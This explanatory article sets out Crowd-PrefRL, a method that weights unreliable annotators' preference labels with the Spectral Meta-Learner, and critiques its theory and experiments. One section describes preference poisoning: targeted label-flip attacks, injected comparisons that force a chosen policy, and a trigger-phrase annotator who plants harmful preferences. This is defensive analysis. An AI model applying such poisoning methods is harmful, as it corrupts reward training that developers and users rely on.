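# Crowd-PrefRL: learning rewards from the preferences of unreliable crowds

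## What problem does Crowd-PrefRL address, and how does it train an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in an environment, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the function that computes this reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A formula that roughly captures such a task using the robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the formula with human judgement. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and pick the better clip in each pair, and a neural network learns a reward function from their choices.

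*Crowd-PrefRL*, by David Chhan, Ellen Novoseller and Vernon Lawhern of the US Army's DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory, adapts the method of learning rewards from preferences to answers from many people, some of them unreliable. It estimates how reliable each person is without any correct answers to check against, and gives more weight to the answers of more reliable people. They posted the paper in January 2024 and revised it substantially in March 2025.

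### From comparisons to a reward

A segment is a short recorded stretch of behaviour: the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. In Crowd-PrefRL's main experiments a segment lasts 50 time steps. An annotator compares two segments, A and B, and gives a preference label, +1 if A is better and −1 if B is. The reward model, a neural network written $\hat r$, assigns a number to each step, and the numbers add up to a score for the whole segment. Two scores then give a predicted probability that the annotator prefers A:

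$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the predicted preference.

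Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(A,B,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}_{[y=1]} \log P[A \succ B] + \mathbb{1}_{[y=-1]} \log P[B \succ A]\Big]$$

For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the annotator chose.

Suppose the reward model scores every step of A at 0.04 and every step of B at 0.02. Over 50 steps the sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that A wins is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, about 0.73. If the annotator answers +1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, and training pushes the sums further apart. If the annotator answers −1, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes them together. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave the other answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts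 the model's prediction therefore moves the model almost three times as hard as one that confirms it. This helps while the model is wrong, but once it is roughly right, one bad label can undo more than one good label adds.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Using this method with only 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in simulated robotics tasks.

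### Many people, treated as one

The loss does not depend on who gave each label. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that every labeler had the same 10% chance of answering at random. On most of their Atari games, human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. They list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the gap.

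Developers of language models adopted the practice of pooling labels. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback. To save money, they collected only one label for most comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) also usually collected one label per comparison, even though they had found that taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

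Very different crowds can produce the same agreement rate of 73%. If every question has a right answer and people err independently, a crowd in which everyone is right 84% of the time has this rate, because two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, and 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A large crowd in which 84% of people are always right and the other 16% are always wrong has the same rate. If one label per pair is collected from either crowd, about 16% of the labels are wrong, and there is no way to tell which crowd supplied them. The second crowd's labels are easy to correct once the 16% are identified, because reversing their answers makes every label right. Repeated labelling, in which several annotators judge the same pair, makes it possible to identify these people.

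A deeper objection to pooling is that people may disagree because they want different things. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it "fundamentally misspecified" to condense many people into a single reward model without taking their differences into account. It argues that current techniques treat disagreement as noise, so the majority wins and smaller groups lose out. Crowd-PrefRL still trains one reward model on one merged set of labels. It mainly addresses unreliability, though the hope is that it can also help find minorities.

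### Careless, random, inverted and coordinated annotators

A careless annotator knows what good behaviour looks like but sometimes labels it wrongly. Casper and colleagues mention flagging attention, time pressure and payment per example, which rewards speed over care, as causes. A careless annotator's labels are still more accurate than chance, whereas a random annotator's labels carry no information.

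An inverted annotator consistently prefers the behaviour that the true reward ranks lower. This may be a saboteur or someone who has mixed up the two buttons. Their labels are as informative as a good annotator's once reversed. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) argue that a learner should trust imperfect annotators, down-weight random ones and flip the labels of inverted ones. They note that many standard methods treat all labels uniformly.

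Coordinated annotators are harder to handle, because a learner with no answer key has little evidence except who agrees with whom. A cartel is a group whose members agree with each other because they label towards a shared target other than the truth. The term comes from the 2014 paper by Parisi and colleagues that introduced the aggregation rule Crowd-PrefRL uses. Chhan and colleagues widen it to any minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's, including people who sincerely want something else. Annotators can also make the same error without coordinating. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of grasping it. The annotators could not see the difference, and adding more annotators with the same view would not have helped.

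Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of preference labels to change what a model trained on them learns. It differs from noise because an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) models an attacker who swaps the winner and loser in up to K of a dataset's N comparisons. A targeted attacker picks the comparisons that will steer training towards a policy the attacker has chosen. Attackers can also add their own comparisons, and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many it takes to force a chosen policy on the learner.

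A poisoner need not look like an annotator who consistently reverses their preferences. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility of an annotator who prefers harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. If the phrase is rare and the annotator otherwise answers honestly, their overall accuracy will look excellent.

### The problem the authors set themselves

Chhan and colleagues consider M annotators and S pairs of segments. Annotator $i$ gives pair $x_k$ a label $f_i(x_k)$, which is +1 or −1. The ground truth for a pair, $y_k$, is the label implied by the unknown true reward $r$. The method must estimate $\hat y_k$ for every pair using only the M-by-S table of labels, with no prior information about any annotator's expertise or error rate.

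Crowd-PrefRL assumes that a majority of the crowd ("at least 51%" in the paper's example) shares an understanding of good behaviour, so that their labels are noisy measurements of the same reward $r$. The remaining annotators may follow a different reward. Without such a majority, the table could not be used to tell the truth from its exact opposite.

Crowd-PrefRL also requires every annotator to answer every question by choosing one of two clips. The original method, by Christiano and colleagues, let people call the clips equally good or say that they could not compare them.

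### The training loop

Algorithm 1 in *Crowd-PrefRL* modifies a single-teacher procedure from *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that tests preference-based methods on simulated teachers with human-like faults. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. **Explore.** The agent first gathers varied behaviour, so that there is something worth comparing. In the procedure of Lee and colleagues it earns a temporary reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited.
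2. **Choose pairs.** An ensemble of reward models, three in the benchmark, predicts the winner of many candidate pairs, and the pairs on which the predictions differ most go to the annotators. If the three models put A's chances at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is worth asking about. If all three say 0.6, it can wait. (Chhan and colleagues describe their own criterion as an entropy-based measure from such an ensemble.)
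3. **Ask everyone.** All M annotators label each chosen pair. A session covers 100 pairs, or 200 for the four-legged walking task.
4. **Aggregate.** The algorithm reduces the M answers for each pair to one label. It can take a majority vote, or use the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML), which weights annotators by a reliability that it infers from their patterns of agreement. The pair and its single label go into a growing dataset.
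5. **Update the reward model** on that dataset, using the cross-entropy loss above.
6. **Train the policy** against the new reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can shift the policy. PPO learns only from recent experience, which suits a reward that keeps changing.
7. **Repeat,** with new pairs from the agent's new behaviour, until the labelling budget runs out.

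The budget is 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 for the four-legged walker, split across ten sessions. With 15 annotators, 1,000 pairs require 15,000 answers, compared with 1,000 from a single teacher.

Chhan and colleagues change only the third and fourth steps of Lee and colleagues' procedure and keep that paper's settings for everything else. Brown and colleagues had already merged several people's answers by majority vote in 2019, so Crowd-PrefRL's contribution to the loop is a better rule for the fourth step. Running the loop once with majority vote and once with SML gives a clean comparison, because any systematic difference between the resulting agents comes from the labels.

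### Why a labelling error outlives its round

A wrong label distorts the reward model used to train the policy, and the policy then produces the segments that annotators see next. Hosseini and colleagues stress that this loop is why unreliable annotators matter so much in interactive training. Chhan and colleagues believe the loop can also help, because slightly better labels early on should give the agent better behaviour to show and hence more useful questions to ask. Small gains in label accuracy might therefore add up, though they did not test this separately.

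Three features of the algorithm make early errors persist. First, the dataset keeps each merged label as it was at the end of its session, even if later estimates of the crowd members' reliability improve. Second, all the reward models in the ensemble learn from the same merged labels. If those labels are consistently wrong, the models will tend to agree on the mistake, and the rule for choosing pairs will be unlikely to select similar pairs again. Third, feedback may stop early. The settings schedule a session every 32,000 steps. If those are steps in the environment, the tenth and last session falls about 320,000 steps into a run of 4 million, and for the rest of the run the policy optimises a reward model that no new labels can correct.

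The way pairs are chosen can also make labeling errors more likely. When Lee and colleagues let a simulated teacher declare ties on a four-legged walking task, the pairs selected by uncertainty-based rules were tied more often than randomly chosen ones, though those rules still trained better agents. Noisy annotators err most on near-ties, and Crowd-PrefRL's annotators cannot declare a tie. In the same benchmark, the two leading algorithms tested often performed poorly with teachers that gave wrong labels, including one that flipped 10% of its answers.

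### Two versions, two levels of confidence

The January 2024 abstract of Crowd-PrefRL presents a framework that "robustly aggregates" crowd feedback, and reports that its agents outperform those trained on majority votes or on any individual's labels in most cases. Chhan and colleagues were more cautious in the revised abstract of March 2025, which offers a "conceptual framework" and describes the results as preliminary. The algorithm is the same in both versions, as are the two limitations they acknowledge: every annotator has to label every pair, and all annotators so far have been simulated.

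## How can it judge annotators without knowing the right answers?

Suppose two people who have never met label the same thousand pairs of clips, and they agree far more often than two coins would. If nothing else links their answers, the likeliest explanation is that both can tell which clip is better. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, turned this intuition into an exact formula. The weights of the Spectral Meta-Learner (SML) come from this formula. (The journal version appeared in 2014.)

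### What agreement reveals

The formula uses each annotator's balanced accuracy, π, which is the average of two rates: how often the annotator is right when A is the better clip, and how often when B is. Someone who always presses the A button scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The quantity 2π − 1 rescales this so that 1 is perfect, 0 is random and −1 is always wrong. The class imbalance b is the share of pairs in which A is better minus the share in which B is. If software shuffles which clip comes first, b is close to zero.

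Parisi and colleagues assume that annotators' errors are independent given the truth. That is, once you know which clip is better, learning that one annotator got the pair wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did.

The covariance of two annotators' labels measures how far the labels move together, after allowing for any general habit of pressing one button. When the truth changes from B to A, annotator i's average label rises by 2(2π<sub>i</sub> − 1), and annotator j's by 2(2π<sub>j</sub> − 1). Under independence, this common response to the truth is the only thing that makes their labels move together. The covariance is therefore the product of the two rises and the variance of a variable that is 1 when A is better and 0 otherwise, which is (1 − b²)/4:

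$$q_{ij} = (2\pi_i - 1)(2\pi_j - 1)(1 - b^2), \qquad i \neq j$$

Each off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is thus the product of one number for annotator i and one for annotator j. With fifteen annotators, 15 numbers determine all 105 covariances. A matrix whose entries all have this form is called rank-one, and its leading eigenvector is that list of numbers, up to a common scale. Sorting the eigenvector's entries therefore ranks the annotators from best to worst.

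Take five annotators with accuracies of 90, 80, 60, 60 and 60%, and balanced classes. Their values of 2π − 1 are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The covariance of the first and second is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, that of the first and third is 0.16, and that of the second and third is 0.12. Someone who sees only the labels can estimate these three covariances and work backwards:

$$\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12} = 0.64 = 0.8^2$$

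The second and third annotators' numbers cancel, leaving the square of the first annotator's. This gives the first annotator's accuracy, 90%, using only the annotators' agreement with one another. The method needs at least three annotators, because a single covariance of 0.48 could come from numbers of 0.8 and 0.6 or from two numbers of about 0.69.

### Why a weighted vote, and why these weights

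SML multiplies each annotator's label by their entry in the eigenvector, $\hat v_i$, adds up the results and takes the sign:

$$\hat y_k = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i f_i(x_k)\,\hat v_i\Big)$$

If the first two annotators in the example choose A and the other three choose B, majority vote picks B by three to two. SML picks A because the weights for A add up to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, while those for B add up to 0.6. Given the annotators' accuracies, A is about 91% likely to be the better clip.

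The ideal rule is maximum likelihood, which picks the answer that makes the observed votes most probable. When errors are independent, this is also a weighted vote. An annotator who is equally accurate on both kinds of pair gets a weight equal to the log-odds of being right, ln(π/(1 − π)). Parisi and colleagues replace this curve with its tangent at π = 0.5, which is 2(2π − 1). The factor of 2 can be dropped because scaling every weight equally doesn't change the result, and the eigenvector gives the remaining weights, 2π − 1.

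The approximation is accurate for weak annotators but poor for strong ones. At 60% accuracy, the log-odds are 0.41 and the tangent gives 0.40. At 90%, they are 2.20 and the tangent gives 1.60, so SML gives the best annotators too little weight. Suppose the first annotator and one of the weak ones choose A while everyone else chooses B. SML scores both options at 1.0, even though A is 60% likely to be right.

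Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that SML may be suboptimal when one member of the ensemble is much better than the rest. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) corrected this by estimating each annotator's two accuracy rates separately and putting them into the full maximum-likelihood formula. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (Alves, Almeida and Pimentel, 2026) includes this version among its rules for combining anomaly detectors for particle collisions. Its ensembles usually did somewhat worse than the best single detector but were more dependable across different kinds of signal.

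### A good crowd and its mirror image

Multiplying every entry of the eigenvector by −1 leaves all the products unchanged, so a crowd with accuracies of 10, 20, 40, 40 and 40% has the same covariances as the crowd above. No statistic computed from the labels alone can distinguish the two, because a mostly wrong crowd could produce the same labels as a mostly right one if the true answers were reversed.

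Parisi and colleagues choose the eigenvector's sign by assuming that most annotators are better than random. They flip the eigenvector if necessary so that most of its entries are positive. An annotator who does worse than random then gets a negative weight, and SML counts their vote for B as evidence for A.

Making most entries positive can give the wrong result. If the accuracies are 90, 80, 45, 45 and 45%, most of the crowd is slightly worse than random, so this rule would reverse the two experts' votes. SML would then be wrong on most pairs, while majority vote would still be right about 71% of the time.

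The majority assumption that Chhan and colleagues make could also be used to choose the eigenvector's sign, but they do not say how their code does this. A standard eigenvector routine can return either sign, and the wrong one would reverse the labels for a whole session.

### The diagonal, and the number of pairs

The product formula does not hold on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, where each entry is the variance of one annotator's labels. With balanced classes and no bias towards either option, this variance is 1 for every annotator, whether they are an expert or guessing at random. The diagonal entries of the rank-one matrix would be 0.64 for the first annotator and 0.04 for each of the weak ones.

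Parisi and colleagues therefore estimate the diagonal from the other entries before computing the eigenvector. They take logarithms, which turns each product into a sum, and solve the resulting linear equations by least squares. They also consider skipping this correction, which was slightly less accurate in their simulations. Skipping it is "generally not consistent", meaning that even unlimited data would not remove the error, though the error shrinks as the crowd grows.

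Chhan and colleagues describe their weights as the lead eigenvector of the empirical covariance matrix and do not mention correcting the diagonal. If they took the shortcut, the effect would be to pull the weights closer together. Here is what it does to the five-annotator crowd, with exact covariances and ties broken by a coin:

| Rule | Relative weights of the 90%, 80% and 60% annotators | Merged label correct |
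|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 : 1 : 1 | 84.7% |
| SML, diagonal uncorrected | 2.2 : 2.1 : 1 | 88.8% |
| SML, diagonal corrected | 4 : 3 : 1 | 89.7% |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.4 : 3.4 : 1 | 90.6% |

Most of the gain over majority vote remains. The omission matters even less in a larger crowd. With 15 annotators whose error rates are spread evenly from 15% to 40%, roughly the range that Chhan and colleagues simulate, the best annotator should get 3.5 times the weight of the worst and would get about 3.1 times. The table also shows that SML doesn't necessarily beat the best individual, who is right 90% of the time in the table's crowd.

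The number of pairs may be a bigger problem. Parisi and colleagues show that the error in an estimated covariance shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Most Crowd-PrefRL sessions have 100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.1. The covariance of 0.48 between the two experts would stand out, but the 0.04 between two weak annotators would be too small to distinguish from noise. The algorithm, as Chhan and colleagues write it, computes the weights afresh at each session and doesn't pool the individual answers from earlier sessions.

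Larger crowds help because each annotator's weight is then estimated from more covariances. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies between 30% and 80%. The most accurate classifier got the largest weight in at least 80% of runs and one of the five largest in more than 99%. Crowd-PrefRL uses far fewer annotators and pairs.

### When a hard pair is hard for everyone

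Independence given the truth requires more than having annotators work separately. Two annotators can still make mistakes on the same pairs, because the options in those pairs are close in quality.

This happens in Crowd-PrefRL's own simulator. Each simulated annotator prefers segment A with the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the two segments' true returns multiplied by a rationality constant β that varies by annotator. Ignoring accidental slips and the small discount on earlier steps, an annotator with β = 1 errs 5% of the time when the returns differ by about 2.9 and 45% of the time when they differ by 0.2. The simulator draws each annotator's mistakes separately, but all annotators are more likely to err when the two returns are close.

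An illustrative calculation, not a published finding, shows how this affects SML. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard, and every annotator errs on 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, for a true accuracy of 75%. On the scale where 0 is random, they score 0.9 on easy pairs and 0.1 on hard ones, so with balanced classes the covariance of any two annotators is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. SML's formula sets this equal to (2π − 1)², which makes 2π − 1 about 0.64 and the estimated accuracy 82%. SML overestimates their accuracy because they agree so strongly on the easy pairs.

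The merged labels are less accurate than the individual estimates suggest. If fifteen independent annotators were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be correct on 98% of pairs. With fifteen of these annotators, it would be correct on about 83%, because each is barely better than chance on hard pairs. Weighting cannot help, because they are all equally reliable.

The correlation between two of these annotators' errors is 0.21, which is not extreme. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same average correlation among ten AI judges choosing between pairs of responses. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), for n judges with average correlation ρ, the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adjusting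 for how hard the weaker judges found each item barely changed the correlations among the strongest judges, so a simple scale of difficulty does not explain all of the dependence.

Some evidence comes from human labels too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used three datasets of questions about how sentences relate, with 100 human answers to each question. Kohli drew ten answers per question at random and found them worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. Because the draws were independent, only differences between the questions could have produced the loss. The questions were not about robot behaviour, and Kohli deliberately sampled equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement, but the same effect probably occurs when people judge clips of a walking robot.

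SML's ranking may still be right even though its accuracy estimates are wrong. If a hard pair shrinks every annotator's score by the same proportion, the covariance between any two annotators is still the product of one number for each. Every weight is then inflated by the same factor, which changes neither the ranking nor the weighted vote. Chhan and colleagues' simulator behaves roughly like this when the two options in a pair are close. On easier pairs, the proportions differ between annotators because the better ones are already nearly perfect and cannot improve much further.

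The ranking fails when people find different things hard. Suppose one person joins the crowd in the calculation and is right on 90% of easy pairs and 90% of hard ones, perhaps because they notice something the others miss. Their covariance with each of the others is 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.40, slightly below the 0.41 between any two of the others. SML would therefore rank this person last, behind people who are right 75% of the time. The matrix would not reveal the mistake, because its off-diagonal entries still fit the rank-one pattern perfectly.

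Some kinds of dependence between annotators can be detected. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, consider groups whose members all rely on the same hidden source. They test sets of four annotators to see whether q<sub>ij</sub>q<sub>kl</sub> equals q<sub>il</sub>q<sub>kj</sub>, as it must if everyone is independent. Pairs that repeatedly fail the test probably belong to the same group. The test can reveal a clique within the crowd, but it misses a difficulty that affects everyone in proportion.

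### The older alternative

Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this problem in 1979, long before SML. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes it as one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. The method uses its current estimates of each annotator's error rates to compute how likely each answer is to be correct, then re-estimates the error rates by comparing each annotator's answers with those probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Each round raises the likelihood of the observed labels or leaves it unchanged.

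The usual starting point is the majority vote, which overrates weak annotators because their own votes count towards the majority. In the five-annotator example, grading against the majority would first score the best annotator at 83% and each of the weak ones at 69%. Later rounds can widen this gap, but the procedure may stop at a local maximum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists. SML avoids this risk because it computes an eigenvector directly.

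The two methods also work well together. Parisi and colleagues ran the iterative procedure on 17 real datasets, each labelled by 33 machine-learning algorithms. On every dataset, starting it from SML's labels gave median balanced accuracy at least as high as starting it from the majority vote.

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that errors are independent and, in its basic form, that all items are equally hard. When combining nine AI judges on one of Kohli's datasets, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another dataset, it beat the majority vote by 89.5% to 88.7%. Ibrahim and colleagues describe extensions that give each item its own difficulty, but these have more parameters to estimate. Parisi and colleagues left the same extension of SML to future work, and Crowd-PrefRL uses SML without it.

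## What did the experiments show?

Chhan and colleagues tested whether SML's merged labels are more accurate than majority vote's, and whether more accurate labels produce better agents. They used three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks with built-in reward functions. The agent controls a two-legged body in Walker-walk, a four-legged body in Quadruped-walk, and a flat, two-legged runner in Cheetah-run. The simulated annotators base their answers on the built-in reward, which serves as the ground truth.

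### The simulated annotators

Each annotator has a rationality constant β, a short-sightedness factor γ and a slip rate ε. For a segment of H steps, the simulator adds up the true reward, counting recent steps more, and compares the totals:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t,a_t), \qquad P[A \succ B] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_A - G_B)}}$$

The annotator picks A with this probability and then, with probability ε, gives the opposite answer by accident. At γ = 0.98, the first of 50 steps counts 37% as much as the last.

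An annotator's rationality, β, matters most when two segments have similar total rewards. Two annotators who both slip 10% of the time, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 10, are each wrong about 10% of the time when the totals differ by 5. When the totals differ by 1, the first is wrong 32% of the time and the second still only 10%.

Chhan and colleagues drew the parameters at random from ranges that put most error rates between 15% and 40%. This is close to the 12–37% that Brown and colleagues found among people in 2019. The ranges changed between versions, as did several of the experiments:

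| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness γ | 0.96 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Rationality β | −0.5 to −1 (as printed) | 0.1 to 10 |
| Slip rate ε | 10% to 50% | 0% to 20% |
| SML's usual lead in label accuracy | 0 to 6 points | 0 to 4 points |
| Crowds used to train agents | 11 annotators | 15 annotators |
| Test of dissenting annotators | 3 random and 3 inverted, out of 15 | 4 of 15, then 40 of 150, with another goal |

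Taken literally, the negative β would make every annotator favour the worse segment. It is presumably a sign error, since the reported error rates are mostly well below 50%. SML's lead may have shrunk because the range of slip rates was narrower in 2025, and weighting helps most when annotators differ in reliability.

### Are the merged labels more accurate?

To compare the two rules, Chhan and colleagues trained an agent on oracle labels, then had simulated crowds label the pairs of segments it produced. They drew 100 random crowds of each size (7, 11 and 15 members). SML made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of cases, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. Its advantage was larger in crowds whose members' error rates varied more, as the theory predicts. SML also beat the most accurate individual in nearly every crowd. These results are for Walker-walk, and Chhan and colleagues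 report similar ones for the other two tasks.

A lead of 4 points over majority vote is surprisingly large for a crowd of 15. If 15 annotators had error rates spread evenly from 15% to 40% and erred independently, their majority would be wrong on only about 3% of pairs, so no rule could improve on it by 4 points. For a lead that large, the annotators must either have higher error rates than these or make many of their mistakes on the same pairs. Shared mistakes are likely on close pairs, where annotators with a high β keep most of their accuracy and SML improves on the majority by giving those annotators more weight.

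### Do better labels train better agents?

For the 2025 version, Chhan and colleagues picked two crowds of 15. In one, SML's error rate was about 4 percentage points lower than majority vote's, and in the other the two were about equal. They trained ten agents per method on each task for 4 million steps, dropped the two with the highest final returns and the two with the lowest, and averaged the other six.

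With the first crowd, agents trained on SML's labels earned more reward than those trained on majority votes in all three tasks. In Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk, the SML agents came close to those trained on oracle labels. With the second crowd, the gap between SML and majority vote was generally smaller. Chhan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 with crowds of 11, where SML led by about 3 points with the favourable crowd.

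The pattern suggests that SML's more accurate labels help the agent, but two crowds are too few to show how much a typical crowd would gain. The first crowd is a favourable case, because a 4-point lead is at the top of the range that covers most of the 2025 crowds. Repeating the training ten times shows how much results vary by chance between training runs, but the variation between crowds remains unknown.

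Averaging the middle six runs gives a fair idea of a typical run but hides failures. If bad labels caused two agents in ten to learn something useless, the reported average would barely change. The error bars are also too short because they reflect only the spread of those six runs. If returns were normally distributed, the bars would be about two-thirds of their proper length.

The experiments support the abstracts' claim that the method usually beats any individual annotator, but only for labels. Chhan and colleagues compared SML's labels with the best annotator's. They list no comparison with an agent trained on one annotator's answers, so the claim isn't supported for agents.

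The training curves also do not show whether small gains in label accuracy compound, since the curves could look the same if each better label helped a little on its own. Label accuracy does not always predict how well an agent will behave, either. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained reward models on preference labels and had a planner search for actions that scored well. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips for a drawer-opening task with a robot arm, and matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The drawer opened in all 20 runs when the planner searched gently, but in none of 20 when it searched harder. Control experiments pointed to the 55 pairs the author could not decide as the cause, because the planner needed the correct order for those close pairs. Crowd-PrefRL trains a policy instead of searching at every step, so the result may not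 carry over directly. Still, a 4-point gain in label accuracy could help a lot or very little, depending on which labels it corrects.

### Annotators who want the opposite, or something else

Only the 2024 version includes a test with hostile annotators. Chhan and colleagues simulated nine honest but noisy annotators, three who answered at random and three who reversed their answers. The SML weights fell into three distinct groups that matched these types, and SML made significantly fewer errors than majority vote.

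Suppose the honest annotators are right 75% of the time, the inverted ones are right 25% of the time, and all err independently. By a rough calculation, majority vote would be right on 81% of pairs, while a rule that ignored the random annotators and reversed the inverted ones would be right on 97%.

The test was easier than the task SML faces during training. Chhan and colleagues computed the weights from all the labels at once, as they had for an earlier plot. On Walker-walk, that means 1,000 pairs, whereas the training loop computes weights from 100. Even if the correct labels were known, 100 pairs would measure the accuracy of an annotator who guesses at random only to within about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for 1,000 pairs. In a single session, that annotator could easily pass for an honest one who is right 60% of the time. Most inverted annotators would probably still stand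 out. Crowd-PrefRL reports weights and label errors for this crowd, but no results for an agent trained on its labels.

In 2025, Chhan and colleagues replaced this test with one about differing goals. They used MO-Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with one reward for moving forward and another for jumping high. They trained an agent on the average of the two rewards and sampled 100 pairs of its trajectories after 25,000 training steps and another 100 pairs after 100,000 steps. Eleven annotators judged the pairs by speed and four by height.

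The weights separated the two groups at 25,000 steps, with a dividing line near zero, but no longer did at 100,000 steps. By then, trajectories that scored well on one reward also scored well on the other, so both groups gave the same answers.

The test was then repeated with 110 annotators in the majority and 40 in the minority. Fitting bell curves to the weights, with a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of curves, gave two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. Running SML separately on the two groups found at 25,000 steps produced merged labels that were wrong on about 1% of pairs for the minority and on none for the majority.

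SML can therefore find a minority only when its members disagree with the majority about the clips they are shown. A minority member's score depends on how closely the two goals align. If the differences in return under the two goals are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the two preferred answers agree with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. At ρ = −0.2 this is 44%, so a careful person with a different goal gets about the same weight as someone guessing. At ρ = 0.9 it is 86%, and the same person looks like a slightly careless member of the majority.

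The agent in this test also learned from both rewards equally. In Crowd-PrefRL's own loop, it would learn mostly from the majority's preferences, so the disagreement might last longer.

### The cost of asking everyone

In 2024, Chhan and colleagues acknowledged the "significant human labeling cost" of having every annotator answer every query. With a crowd of 15, training one agent takes 15,000 labels, or 30,000 for the four-legged walker. At five seconds an answer, 15,000 labels take about 21 hours, or 83 minutes per person, spread over ten sessions that all 15 people must attend. Each additional run needs new labels because each new agent produces new clips. Ten runs on each of the three tasks would take 600,000 answers for one crowd and one voting rule.

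People recruited online rarely answer every question. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected about 50 answers per pair from 2,033 people, who could stop whenever they liked. The average participant gave 138 answers, about 2% of the 6,000 questions. Two participants had on average only three or four questions in common, far too few to estimate how closely their answers agree.

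### Do simulated annotators resemble people?

Metcalf and colleagues compared their human crowd with oracle labels on three walker tasks: standing, running and walking (the Walker-walk task that Crowd-PrefRL also uses). In the first round of feedback, the crowd's most common answer matched the oracle's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. These figures are probably lower because people could declare ties and the oracle never did. Even so, the majority of 50 independent annotators with the simulator's error rates would almost always be right, so many of the people must have disagreed with the true reward in the same way.

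In a small study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, most of the five volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return in one kind of comparison, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy. Reweighting a crowd does not help when most of its members, including the most consistent ones, depart from the reward in the same way.

The simulator's individual error rates look more realistic. Bakshi and Bose used public crowd-sourced labels that matched the true ranking on 73% of pairs for a simulated cheetah and 64% for a hopper. But real mistakes seem to be more widely shared than simulated ones.

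Agreement between people also changes during training. Metcalf and colleagues found that Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. When two answers are equally common, a kappa of 0.1 corresponds to an average covariance of about 0.1, which is no larger than the sampling error with 100 pairs. SML's weights would therefore be least reliable in the early sessions, when Chhan and colleagues expect better labels to help most.

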